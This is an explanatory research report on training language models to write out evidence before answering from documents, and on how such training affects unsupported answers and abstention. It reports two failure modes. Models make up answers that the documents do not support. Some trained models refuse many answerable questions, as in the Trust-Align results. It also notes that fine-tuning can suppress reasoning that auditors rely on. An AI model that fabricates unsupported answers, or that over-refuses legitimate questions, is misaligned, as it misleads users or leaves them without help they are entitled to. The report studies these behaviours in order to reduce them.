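# Training language models to reason through evidence before answering from documents: effects on hallucination and abstention

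## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from documents?

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In document-grounded question answering, a user gives the model a question and some documents, and the model should answer only from those documents. It can go wrong by giving an answer the documents don't justify, or by declining to answer when they do justify one. Several research groups have tried to reduce both errors by training models to write out the relevant evidence, and whether it is sufficient, before answering. How well this works depends partly on what counts as an error, and researchers use "hallucination" to mean several different things.

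Consider a short invented passage:

> The Harrow Street library closed for roof repairs on 3 March. Until it reopens, readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall.

"Where can readers borrow the children's books?" is an *answerable question* because the passage supports the answer "the town hall". "When will the library reopen?" is an *unanswerable question* because the passage mentions a reopening but gives no date. The right response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the supplied documents do not contain enough evidence. Replying "in September" would be an *unsupported answer*, and declining to answer the question about the children's books would be a *false abstention*.

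### Support and truth

Suppose the library does reopen in September, and the announcement was in the model's training data. The answer "in September" is true but unsupported, because it can't be inferred from the passage. Someone who asks about a company's private files needs answers that come from those files. A model that fills gaps from memory may make up answers there, because its training data didn't include the files.

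Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, distinguish a "factual hallucination", which is a wrong answer, from a "grounding violation", which is an answer that the system's documents don't support, whether or not it is right. They tested three commercial systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component picks passages from a collection and the system adds them to the prompt for the model to use in answering the question. The search can miss the relevant passage, and the model then has to rely on its own memory.

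The test collection held one document for each of 1,000 factual questions, but 18 of the documents turned out to lack the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues put those 18 questions to each of three systems three times. Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were true. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 33 as correct, even though the documents didn't contain them. Over the full set, the three systems were right 97.0–98.0% of the time when they answered, but they answered the 18 unanswerable questions at rates ranging from 16.7% to 98.1%. The system with the lowest rate comes from the researchers' own company, and 18 questions is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

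Other researchers make the same distinction under other names. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the supplied text. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it is unfaithful. If the library notice had the closing date wrong, a model that repeated the date would be faithful to the notice but factually wrong. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) therefore warn that their answerability labels describe the supplied evidence, not the truth about the world.

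Some papers also count false abstentions as hallucinations. *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test built on corporate sustainability reports, calls unsupported content an "additive" hallucination and a failure to answer despite relevant evidence an "omissive" one. In this report, "hallucination" mainly means an unsupported answer, and false abstention is a separate term because a model can reduce one while increasing the other.

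An unsupported answer can also look like caution. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models about items added to Minecraft after the documents' cut-off date. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives (4 points, according to later documentation). Gemma 4 31B replied that its context listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, which is a proper abstention. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, made up the figure 8. Qwen3 32B said that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. This sounds like a careful correction, but an item missing from the documents may still exist.

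### When do the documents suffice?

A document can be highly relevant to a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A text explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but doesn't answer the question, while a text that places room 404 at CERN does.

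*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question would be plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place as its answer. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train ride from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

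This definition needs no answer key, so a program can apply it while a system is running. It also doesn't require the context to be true, so a context that contains a wrong answer can be sufficient. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to 115 question-and-context pairs, and it agreed with existing human labels on 93% of them. They then ran it on standard test sets, including MuSiQue, whose questions require the reader to combine facts from several passages. In a sample of MuSiQue questions that the dataset's makers label answerable, it judged 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Some of that figure is rater error, and the researchers had shortened long contexts, but a dataset's "answerable" label still doesn't guarantee that the context contains the necessary evidence.

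On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not, the models of 2024 behaved as follows (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
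| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations, because they allow a model to fill gaps from memory. By that definition, GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate, 15.4%, when the context was insufficient. A stricter definition requires answers to come from the documents, so it also counts correct answers that the model guessed or remembered. This raises GPT-4o's rate to 38.5% and puts Gemini 1.5 Flash first, at 26.9%, so the choice of definition can change the ranking. The ranking is uncertain under either definition, because with 52 questions each one shifts a rate by about two percentage points.

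Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning mode. With one round of retrieval, the models correctly abstained on an average of 56.4% of unanswerable questions. Among the open-weight models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

The evidence is mixed on whether retrieval itself makes models more likely to guess. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions, when it had no documents, and on 18.6% when it had them. They interpret this as a loss of the ability to abstain, but 77.4% of the questions came with sufficient context, so a model that abstained only when the context was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6%. The rise in Gemma's wrong answers is more worrying, from 10.2% with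 no context to 66.1% with insufficient context, although the second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context. Thakur and colleagues, who counted abstentions only on unanswerable questions, found that retrieval instead raised the average abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%.

A system can also respond to missing evidence by searching again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, report higher accuracy from a Google product that checks for sufficient context and runs a new search when something is missing. Thakur and colleagues tested a simpler version of their own, in which up to two extra rounds of retrieval cut correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

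### Scoring answers and abstentions

Take a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. Model A always answers. Model B is cautious, sometimes too cautious.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 72 | 64 |
| Answerable: wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Answerable: false abstention | 0 | 16 |
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 0 | 18 |
| Unanswerable: unsupported answer | 20 | 2 |
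| Overall accuracy | 72% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 45% | 85% |
| Refusal F1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unsupported-answer rate | 100% | 10% |

Sun and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on answerable questions and its accuracy on unanswerable ones. Model A gets (90% + 0%) / 2 = 45%, and Model B gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. A model that always answers or always abstains cannot score above 50%.

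In overall accuracy, this 40-point gap shrinks to 10 points, and a different mix of questions would reverse it. If both models keep the same success rates, Model A scores higher when more than 90% of the questions are answerable. At 95%, it would score 85.5% against 80.5%, even though it never abstains. Real tests also tend to contain mostly answerable questions. In the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues, 608 of 736 questions are answerable, so a system that answers everything makes the right choice between answering and abstaining 82.6% of the time.

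*Refusal F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for abstentions. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were right, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Model B abstained 34 times, 18 of them rightly, so its precision is 18/34 = 0.53. Its recall is 18/20 = 0.90, which gives a refusal F1 of 2 × 0.53 × 0.90 / (0.53 + 0.90) = 0.67.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) recommends refusal F1 because it penalizes blanket caution as well as reckless answering, but it penalizes blanket caution heavily only when unanswerable questions are rare. A model that always abstained would get 0.33 on the 80/20 test but 0.67 on an even split, the same as Model B here. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one comparison model answered no supported question correctly and still had a refusal F1 of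 0.667. The score is therefore of little use without the accuracy on answerable questions.

The *unsupported-answer rate* is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway. *RefusalBench* (2025) calls this the "missed refusal rate" and pairs it with a "false refusal rate" for answerable questions. Metrics with the same name can have different formulas. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) also reports an unsupported-answer rate on answerable questions, where a model can have good evidence and still give an answer the evidence does not support. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports an "abstention F1" whose recall counts every wrong answer as a missed abstention. With 18 correct abstentions, 2 unsupported answers and 8 wrong answers to answerable questions, recall would be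 0.90 by the usual formula and 0.64 by this one.

All of these scores depend on telling abstentions apart from answers. *MARO* (2026), an evaluation on Korean policy reports, describes a system that mostly hedged on unanswerable questions by acknowledging the gap and then offering related information. The system looks careful or reckless depending on whether such replies count as abstentions. On 80 unanswerable cases, the language model judge matched human verdicts about refusal on only 45, while a set of fixed rules matched them on 67.

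### The training methods

*Chain-of-thought* means that a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. A user can ask for this in the prompt, or a developer can train the model to do it. When the steps cover what is relevant in the documents, what it shows, and whether it is enough to answer the question, they form an *evidence trace*. For the reopening question, a trace might state that the passage mentions a reopening but gives no date, and that the evidence is therefore insufficient, after which the model abstains.

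*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on example pairs of prompt and desired response. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as imitation of an expert. For a question q, documents C and a target text y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the next-token cross-entropy loss:

> L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

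P is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum covers only the target text, so the model receives the question and documents as input but isn't penalized for failing to predict them.

*Answer-only fine-tuning* and *trace fine-tuning* can use this same loss. In answer-only fine-tuning, y is the final answer or abstention, and trace fine-tuning adds the evidence trace before it. The choice of examples matters as much as the format, because training without any abstentions among the targets can leave a model unable to abstain. Fine-tuned models are usually compared with the *untuned model*, the released instruction-following model before this training.

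Most of these experiments use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which freeze the model's original weights and add the product of two thin trainable matrices to selected weight matrices. Li and colleagues and Sato and colleagues both use adapters of rank 16. At that rank, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes it practical to train several versions of one model and compare them.

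In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer, while a *step reward* also scores intermediate steps. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess can never do worse than an abstention. The alternative is to penalize wrong answers. Do Rosario and colleagues work out the arithmetic for scoring finished systems, and it also applies to training. If a wrong answer loses k points, an abstention scores 0, and the model is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above k/(k + 1). With k = 4, that threshold is 80%.

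## What does fine-tuning on answers alone teach a model?

Fine-tuning on answers alone can leave out two different things. The training set may contain no unanswerable questions, so that abstention is never the right response. The target texts may also contain no written steps, so that the model gets no practice in checking the evidence before it answers. The Harrow Street library notice shows how the two can combine:

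| Training set | "Where can readers borrow the children's books?" | "When will the library reopen?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, no abstentions | "The town hall" | Question left out |
| Answers and abstentions | "The town hall" | Abstention |
| Traces, no abstentions | Evidence trace, then "the town hall" | Question left out |
| Traces and abstentions | Evidence trace, then "the town hall" | Evidence trace noting that the passage gives no date, then abstention |

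The first two rows are both answer-only fine-tuning, although papers often use the term only for the first. If a model trained on reasoning traces and abstentions beats one trained on answers without abstentions, either the traces or the abstentions could explain the result. Isolating the effect of the traces would require training on identical examples with and without them. Adding abstentions has a large effect even when the model writes no reasoning traces.

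### Training sets without abstentions

The idea that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess predates most work on answering from documents. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer from memory. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to answer every training question, whether or not it knows the answer. They argued that a model can't learn to say "I don't know" if it never sees that response as a target.

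They first ask the model every question in the training set and compare its replies with the answer key. They add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model's reply was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the result with the usual cross-entropy loss. On FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, LLaMA-13B refused to answer 95.9% of the questions after this training, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, although the prompt allowed it to refuse.

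FalseQA contains only questions that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The same experiment gives only mixed support to the claim that ordinary fine-tuning makes models guess more. On all three refusal tests, the fine-tuned 3B and 13B models refused less often than their pretrained versions, but the fine-tuned 7B model refused more often.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, and found that abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests this happened because the training data lacked such questions. Training sets for retrieval systems have had a similar gap. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), earlier work generally put only helpful documents in the prompt and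 trained the model to give the correct answer.

R-Tuning's labels don't transfer directly to document-grounded question answering, because they depend on what the model remembers. Labels for this task have to depend on the documents instead, and ideally the training data should include the same question both with and without enough evidence to answer it.

### One question in four contexts

Sato and colleagues built Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training on this principle. The method turns each question into four training examples with increasing amounts of evidence. For example, this invented question needs two facts: "In what year did the building that is lending out the Harrow Street library's children's books open?"

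| Context | Contents | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| C0: unsupported | A notice about swimming lessons on Harrow Street | Abstain |
| C1: partial | The library notice, which says the books are at the town hall | Abstain |
| C2: just sufficient | The library notice, plus "The town hall opened in 1887" | 1887 |
| C3: redundant | Everything in C2, plus "The town hall's clock dates from 1902" | 1887 |

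C1 is the hardest of these to handle. It is on topic and names the right building, so a guess at the year would look reasonable, but it lacks the fact that settles the question. The "boundary" in the method's name is the step from C1 to C2.

To measure which way the model leans in a context, Sato and colleagues compare the probability of the answer with the probability of abstaining:

> s = log P(start of the answer) − log P(abstention)

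A positive score means the model favors answering. The simplest version uses only the first token of the answer. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.3 in C1 and abstention 0.6, the score s₁ is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, so the model would rightly abstain.

The training loss is a weighted sum of several parts. The *level loss* is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the right response in each context:

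> L_level = −log P(abstention | C0) − log P(abstention | C1) − log P(answer | C2) − log P(answer | C3)

(The published formula omits the C2 term, apparently by mistake, since the text and the training data both include it.) This loss treats the four examples separately, so a model can reduce it and still lean only weakly toward the right response on either side of the boundary. The *flip loss* therefore demands a margin m on both sides:

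> L_flip = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

With an illustrative margin of 1, the C1 score of −0.69 gives a penalty of 0.31. The penalty reaches zero only when the preferred response (abstention in C1, the answer in C2) is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. An additional *pre-boundary loss* applies the same kind of penalty to C0 and C1, so the partial context counts twice.

Extra evidence shouldn't talk the model out of a supported answer, and the *stability loss* penalizes a fall in the score between C2 and C3 that exceeds an allowance δ:

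> L_stab = max(0, (s₂ − s₃) − δ)

Suppose the score is 0.69 in C2, and the sentence about the clock lowers it to −0.22. The score falls by 0.91, so the penalty is 0.41 if the allowance is 0.5. Finally, the *recall loss*, max(0, m − s), applies to ordinary answerable questions and discourages the model from abstaining on them.

None of these terms rewards a written explanation. The trained model outputs either a short answer or an abstention.

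### What abstentions add by themselves

Sato and colleagues took 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets whose questions require combining facts. They paired each question with four contexts, which produced 4,800 examples with sufficient context and 4,800 with insufficient context. They then trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of them on only the examples with sufficient context. The other three were trained on all 9,600 examples and differed in how they learned to abstain.

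One of these used a reject token, an idea from SEAL, the method that Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, developed for answering from memory. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the correct next token, but SEAL moves a share α of the target probability to the reject token when the model's own prediction is wrong:

> α = τ × (1 − P(correct token) / P(model's top choice))

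The cap τ is 0.5 in their experiments. If the model assigns probability 0.1 to the correct token and 0.4 to its most likely token, α is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375. The target becomes 62.5% correct token and 37.5% reject token, so the model can reduce its loss by raising the reject token's probability as well as by memorizing the fact. A further penalty discourages it from rejecting tokens that it predicts correctly. When the model generates text, a search over several candidate answers lowers the scores of those with a high reject probability. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that refuses outright. It answered more known questions correctly than R-Tuning and refused more unknown ones.

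Sato and colleagues simplified this for documents. Their SEAL-style version trains the model to output the reject token whenever the context is insufficient, whether or not the model could answer without the context. Their R-Tuning-style version trains the model to label each context "sure" or "unsure", and a calibrated threshold then determines whether the model answers.

| | Answerable examples only | Boundary training | SEAL-style | R-Tuning-style |
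|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains in C0 and C1 | 0.000 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.904 |
| Favors answering in C2 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.930 | 0.570 |
| Still favors answering in C3, without a large drop | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.904 | 0.456 |
| First favors answering exactly at C2 | 0.000 | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.412 |
| Unsupported answers, unanswerable questions | 0.778 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.163 |
| Unsupported answers, answerable questions | 0.248 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.115 |
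| False abstention | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| Answer F1 | 0.660 | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.544 |

Answer F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and is unrelated to refusal F1. The last four rows come from separate test questions, not from the four-context chains.

The version trained only on answerable examples gave unsupported answers to 77.8% of the unanswerable questions. Every version also trained on insufficient contexts reduced this to 16.3% or less, without any written reasoning. The choice among the better methods matters far less. Boundary training beat the SEAL-style version by 0.6 percentage points overall but did worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA (18.0% against 16.7%). With one training run per method, these differences are too small to show which is better. The SEAL-style version was much steadier when redundant evidence was added.

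Sato and colleagues didn't train a version on all four contexts with the level loss alone, so the table doesn't show how much the boundary losses contribute. They also give no figures for Qwen before fine-tuning, and it may have guessed just as often then. If so, the answerable examples didn't teach it to guess, but only failed to teach it to abstain.

The 77.8% is a little odd, because a model that always answers should give unsupported answers to 100% of unanswerable questions. Perhaps this one sometimes declined in its own words, the automatic judge accepted answers that it should have rejected, or some of the "unanswerable" contexts did contain the answer. Sato and colleagues checked their data and graded the answers automatically, and they note that human checks would make the results more reliable. None of this is likely to explain a gap of more than 60 points, but it is a reason to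 ignore small gaps. The experiment also covers only one small Qwen model, so the size of the effect could differ in Llama, Gemma or Mistral.

### The price of abstention

Boundary training made the model abstain on 23.4% of answerable questions and lowered its answer F1 from 0.660 to 0.584. Exact matches with the reference answer fell by only about 9 points, from 54.6% to 45.9% of questions. If the two versions differed only in when they abstained, most of the false abstentions replaced answers that were wrong or worded differently from the reference.

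Developers can adjust the share of unanswerable examples. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a paper on a model for answering banking questions, tried shares from 10% to 30% in two-point steps and found the best trade-off at 22%. With too few unanswerable examples, the model produced plausible but unsupported answers, and above 26% it declined too many answerable questions. The share in the boundary-training chains is 50%, which may have contributed to the false abstentions, although the best share probably depends on the data and the loss.

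The loss of accuracy on answerable questions can be much larger on a test that differs from the training data. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align, a method that trains models to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer. It raised correct abstention in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A 7B version showed the same pattern.

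This test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it also accepts answers from the model's own memory. If the search missed the relevant page, the test counts abstaining as a failure even when the documents don't contain the answer. The trained 3B model also abstained on 395 answerable questions, but the untuned version had answered only 43.2% of those correctly. Other models averaged 65.7% on the same questions, however, so many of them were answerable in practice. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

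Training on abstentions makes a model abstain more. Teaching it to recognize when it should abstain is harder, and written reasoning steps might help with that.

### When the written steps disappear

Answer-only fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on questions with good evidence. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer from retrieved documents and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The factuality score is the share of correct answers minus the share of hallucinated ones, so declining to answer scores zero. The untuned model averaged 78.4%, and training it only on final answers lowered the average to 73.1%. The full method, which adds misleading passages and a written plan of reasoning to the training data, reached 83.8%.

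Kachuee and colleagues state that a model should refrain from answering when it lacks the information, but their results give little evidence of whether training achieved this. They report refusal rates for the untuned model and the full method, without separating correct abstentions from false ones. For the answer-only version, they report only the factuality score, which could have fallen because of more wrong answers or more refusals.

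Scores fell most on HotpotQA (from 93% to 63%) and on FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions that often require calculation. HotpotQA accounts for nearly half of the average drop, and each of the three scores is based on 100 questions. Working through a problem in steps helps on all three, and the test prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Training on bare answers may have weakened the model's ability to follow that instruction, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a comparison version trained on written reasoning with a fixed set of steps did about as badly on the same three benchmarks.

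*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) directly measured the loss of reasoning in *reasoning models*, which developers have trained to write a reasoning trace, set off by markers, before the final answer. Ordinary question-and-answer pairs contain no trace, so a model fine-tuned on them can learn to leave it out. Twist and colleagues call this *reasoning-trace collapse*.

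The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The target responses included explanations, but outside the separate reasoning block. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the models on chemistry, school-level mathematics (GSM8K) and programming. A program classified the reasoning trace in each response as valid, empty, missing or truncated. A valid trace is complete, has some content and is separate from the answer, but its reasoning can still be wrong. The researchers also calculated accuracy on only the responses with valid traces, which helps to distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has stopped reasoning.

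In three of the four models, valid traces on chemistry questions fell to essentially zero while accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B went from 28.9% correct with 73.0% valid traces to 54.1% correct with no valid traces. A developer who looked only at chemistry accuracy would have thought the training had succeeded. In mathematics, which the training data didn't cover, valid traces fell from 98.4% to 60.2% and accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. The model was still right 98.4% of the time when it produced a valid trace.

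Most of Qwen's errors in mathematics came from the 18% of responses in which it began a reasoning trace but never finished it, and so gave no usable answer. In about 22% of responses it skipped the reasoning and left the trace empty, but the figures imply that more than nine in ten of those were correct. Olmo-3-7B left traces unfinished more often, in 55.1% of its responses, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 96.5% to 41.4%.

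*Loss masking* is a cheap way to limit the collapse. When a training example has no reasoning, some chat formats insert an empty reasoning block before the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning includes the tokens of that block in the loss, so it directly rewards the model for writing an empty trace. Masking leaves those tokens in the text but removes their terms from the sum. The model still learns the answer, and no longer gets a reward for skipping the reasoning. Twist and colleagues compared two forms of masking with *distillation*, in which a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, wrote reasoning traces for the training examples. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows (all figures are percentages):

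| Training | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid traces | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty block, no masking | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No reasoning block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty block masked | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Empty block and prompt masked | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
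| Traces from GPT-5 mini | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Masking preserved the traces and the mathematics scores, but the model gained less on chemistry than it did when it stopped reasoning. Distillation came close to preserving the traces and mathematics scores while also achieving the larger chemistry gain. In Olmo, however, distillation left only 21.9% of the mathematics responses with a valid trace, the worst result of any method. Masking left Olmo with valid traces in 69.3% or 52.5% of mathematics responses, depending on the form of masking, compared with 79.7% when the empty block was left unmasked.

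Twist and colleagues didn't test document-grounded questions or abstention, so a model might still abstain well after losing its reasoning traces. *Why2Speak* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a model that must decide whether to intervene or hold back. Fine-tuning on the decision alone improved the model's decisions when it answered without reasoning, but suppressed the reasoning people would need to audit those decisions. A masked version kept writing its reasoning in about 99% of test cases, but got no better at the hard ones. Most of its training examples were decisions the model already made correctly, so they did little to correct its confident mistakes.

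## How is a model trained to write out its evidence steps?

Trace fine-tuning can use the same loss as answer-only fine-tuning, so most of the work goes into preparing the data. A developer chooses the steps, obtains a trace for each training example, discards bad traces, and joins each remaining trace to its answer in a single target text, which the model learns to produce.

### A pair of training records

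These two invented records ask the same question about the Harrow Street library and differ in only one document:

| Part | Answerable record | Unanswerable record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer only from the documents. First state which documents are relevant, then quote the evidence, then judge whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, reply "The documents do not say." | The same |
| Document 1 | The Harrow Street library closed for roof repairs on 3 March. Until it reopens, readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall. | The same |
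| Document 2 | Swimming lessons on Harrow Street start at nine on Saturdays. | The same |
| Document 3 | The town hall opened in 1887. | The town hall's clock dates from 1902. |
| Question | In what year did the building that is lending out the library's children's books open? | The same |
| Target: relevance | Documents 1 and 3 are relevant. Document 2 is about swimming lessons. | Documents 1 and 3 are relevant. Document 2 is about swimming lessons. |
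| Target: evidence | Document 1: "readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall". Document 3: "The town hall opened in 1887." | Document 1: "readers can borrow its children's books from the town hall". Document 3: "The town hall's clock dates from 1902." |
| Target: sufficiency | Sufficient. Document 1 identifies the building and Document 3 gives the year it opened. | Insufficient. Document 1 identifies the building, but Document 3 dates only its clock. |
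| Target: answer | 1887 | The documents do not say. |

The model receives the first five rows as input, and the four target rows form one continuous text. The unanswerable record lacks one necessary fact, like the partial contexts in boundary training, and it also contains a misleading year. Other templates divide the work differently. For example, *ESG-Bench*, by Sun and colleagues, uses four steps.

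The loss covers every token of the target text. If t is the trace and a is the answer, the probability of the whole target splits into two parts:

> log P(t, a | q, C) = log P(t | q, C) + log P(a | q, C, t)

The first part teaches the model to write the trace from the question and documents. The second teaches it to answer correctly given the trace. During training, that trace always comes from the record, but in use the model relies on whatever trace it has just written.

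### Where the traces come from

Paying people to write traces is expensive, so researchers have mostly had a stronger model write them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had GPT-4 write notes and answers for 10,000 questions and checked a small sample by hand. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, gave GPT-4 the question, the documents and the correct answer, and asked for reasoning that leads to that answer.

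A model can also write the evidence steps it is trained on. In *InstructRAG* (2024), the model explains how the documents lead to the known answer, and a program checks that the explanation contains that answer. Explanations built from a fixed template worked much worse. The template picked out documents by searching for the words of the answer, so it could select a passage that contains "1887" but is not about the town hall's opening.

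A trace writer that knows the answer can work backward and produce a justification that only sounds plausible. Withholding the answer lowered *InstructRAG*'s accuracy only slightly, so the writer may not need to see it.

Filtering removes some of the bad traces. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 examples with GPT-4 and kept 2,000. They discarded every trace that led to a wrong answer and, for questions with long answers, every trace whose citations scored below 0.8 on precision or recall. A model trained on these 2,000 examples was 3.1 to 3.7 points more accurate, depending on the test, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples.

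A trace can contain errors even when its final answer is correct. In an example from Xia and colleagues, their trained model answers a question about when the film *Catch Me If You Can* was made. The model quotes a sentence that gives 7 February 2002 as the start of filming, but then writes that filming started in April. It also cites a passage about a different film, released in 1989. Its final answer, 2002, is correct, so a filter that checked only the answer would have kept this trace.

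### How the steps could help or hurt

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows an answer can't change it. When the trace comes first, the model chooses its answer right after writing out the relevant quotations. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question asking when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. A model fine-tuned on answers replied "2016", apparently because of a passage about Chicago's bid for the 2016 games. The model that wrote notes before answering noted that the passage didn't include the outcome of the bid, then found the correct year, 1996, in the next passage.

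Writing the evidence before the answer also makes it easier for the model to abstain. If it first writes that Document 3 dates only the clock, abstaining follows naturally, but if it starts its reply with "1902", it has already committed to an answer.

Xia and colleagues tested whether their traces were useful by adding them to the prompts of models that hadn't had this training. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 53.4% to 79.2% on FEVER, a test in which a model decides whether documents support a claim, refute it, or provide too little information. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, its score rose only from 53.5% to 54.2%. Each trace ended with an analysis that usually stated the conclusion, so the models may simply have copied it.

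Because each step depends on the text before it, mistakes can carry forward. If a model gets each of three steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be right about 86% of the time. A model that wrongly dismisses Document 3 as irrelevant has no opening date to quote, so it will probably abstain on a question it could have answered. It has also had little practice recovering from such errors, because its training traces are supposed to be correct.

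Xia and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model had more trouble with long traces than with short ones, and suspected that errors were building up. They therefore trained it first on the relevance step alone, masking everything after it, then on that step plus the quoted evidence, and finally on the full text. This improved accuracy by 1.9 to 2.7 points over training on full traces from the start.

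Another risk is that the trace makes up most of the loss. In the answerable record above, the trace has 46 words and the answer has one. If every word contributed equally, the answer would account for about 2% of the loss, and so would the word "sufficient" or "insufficient", which determines whether the model should answer. A model could therefore lower its loss considerably by learning the style of the traces while still misjudging the evidence. A developer could give the judgment and answer more weight, but the early designs mostly used the ordinary loss.

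Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in the longer target, which includes reasoning as well as the answer. Based on their *RAFT* experiments, they argue that reasoning gives the model more to learn from, whereas training on short answers alone can make the loss fall quickly and lead the model to overfit. Both effects could occur in the same training run.

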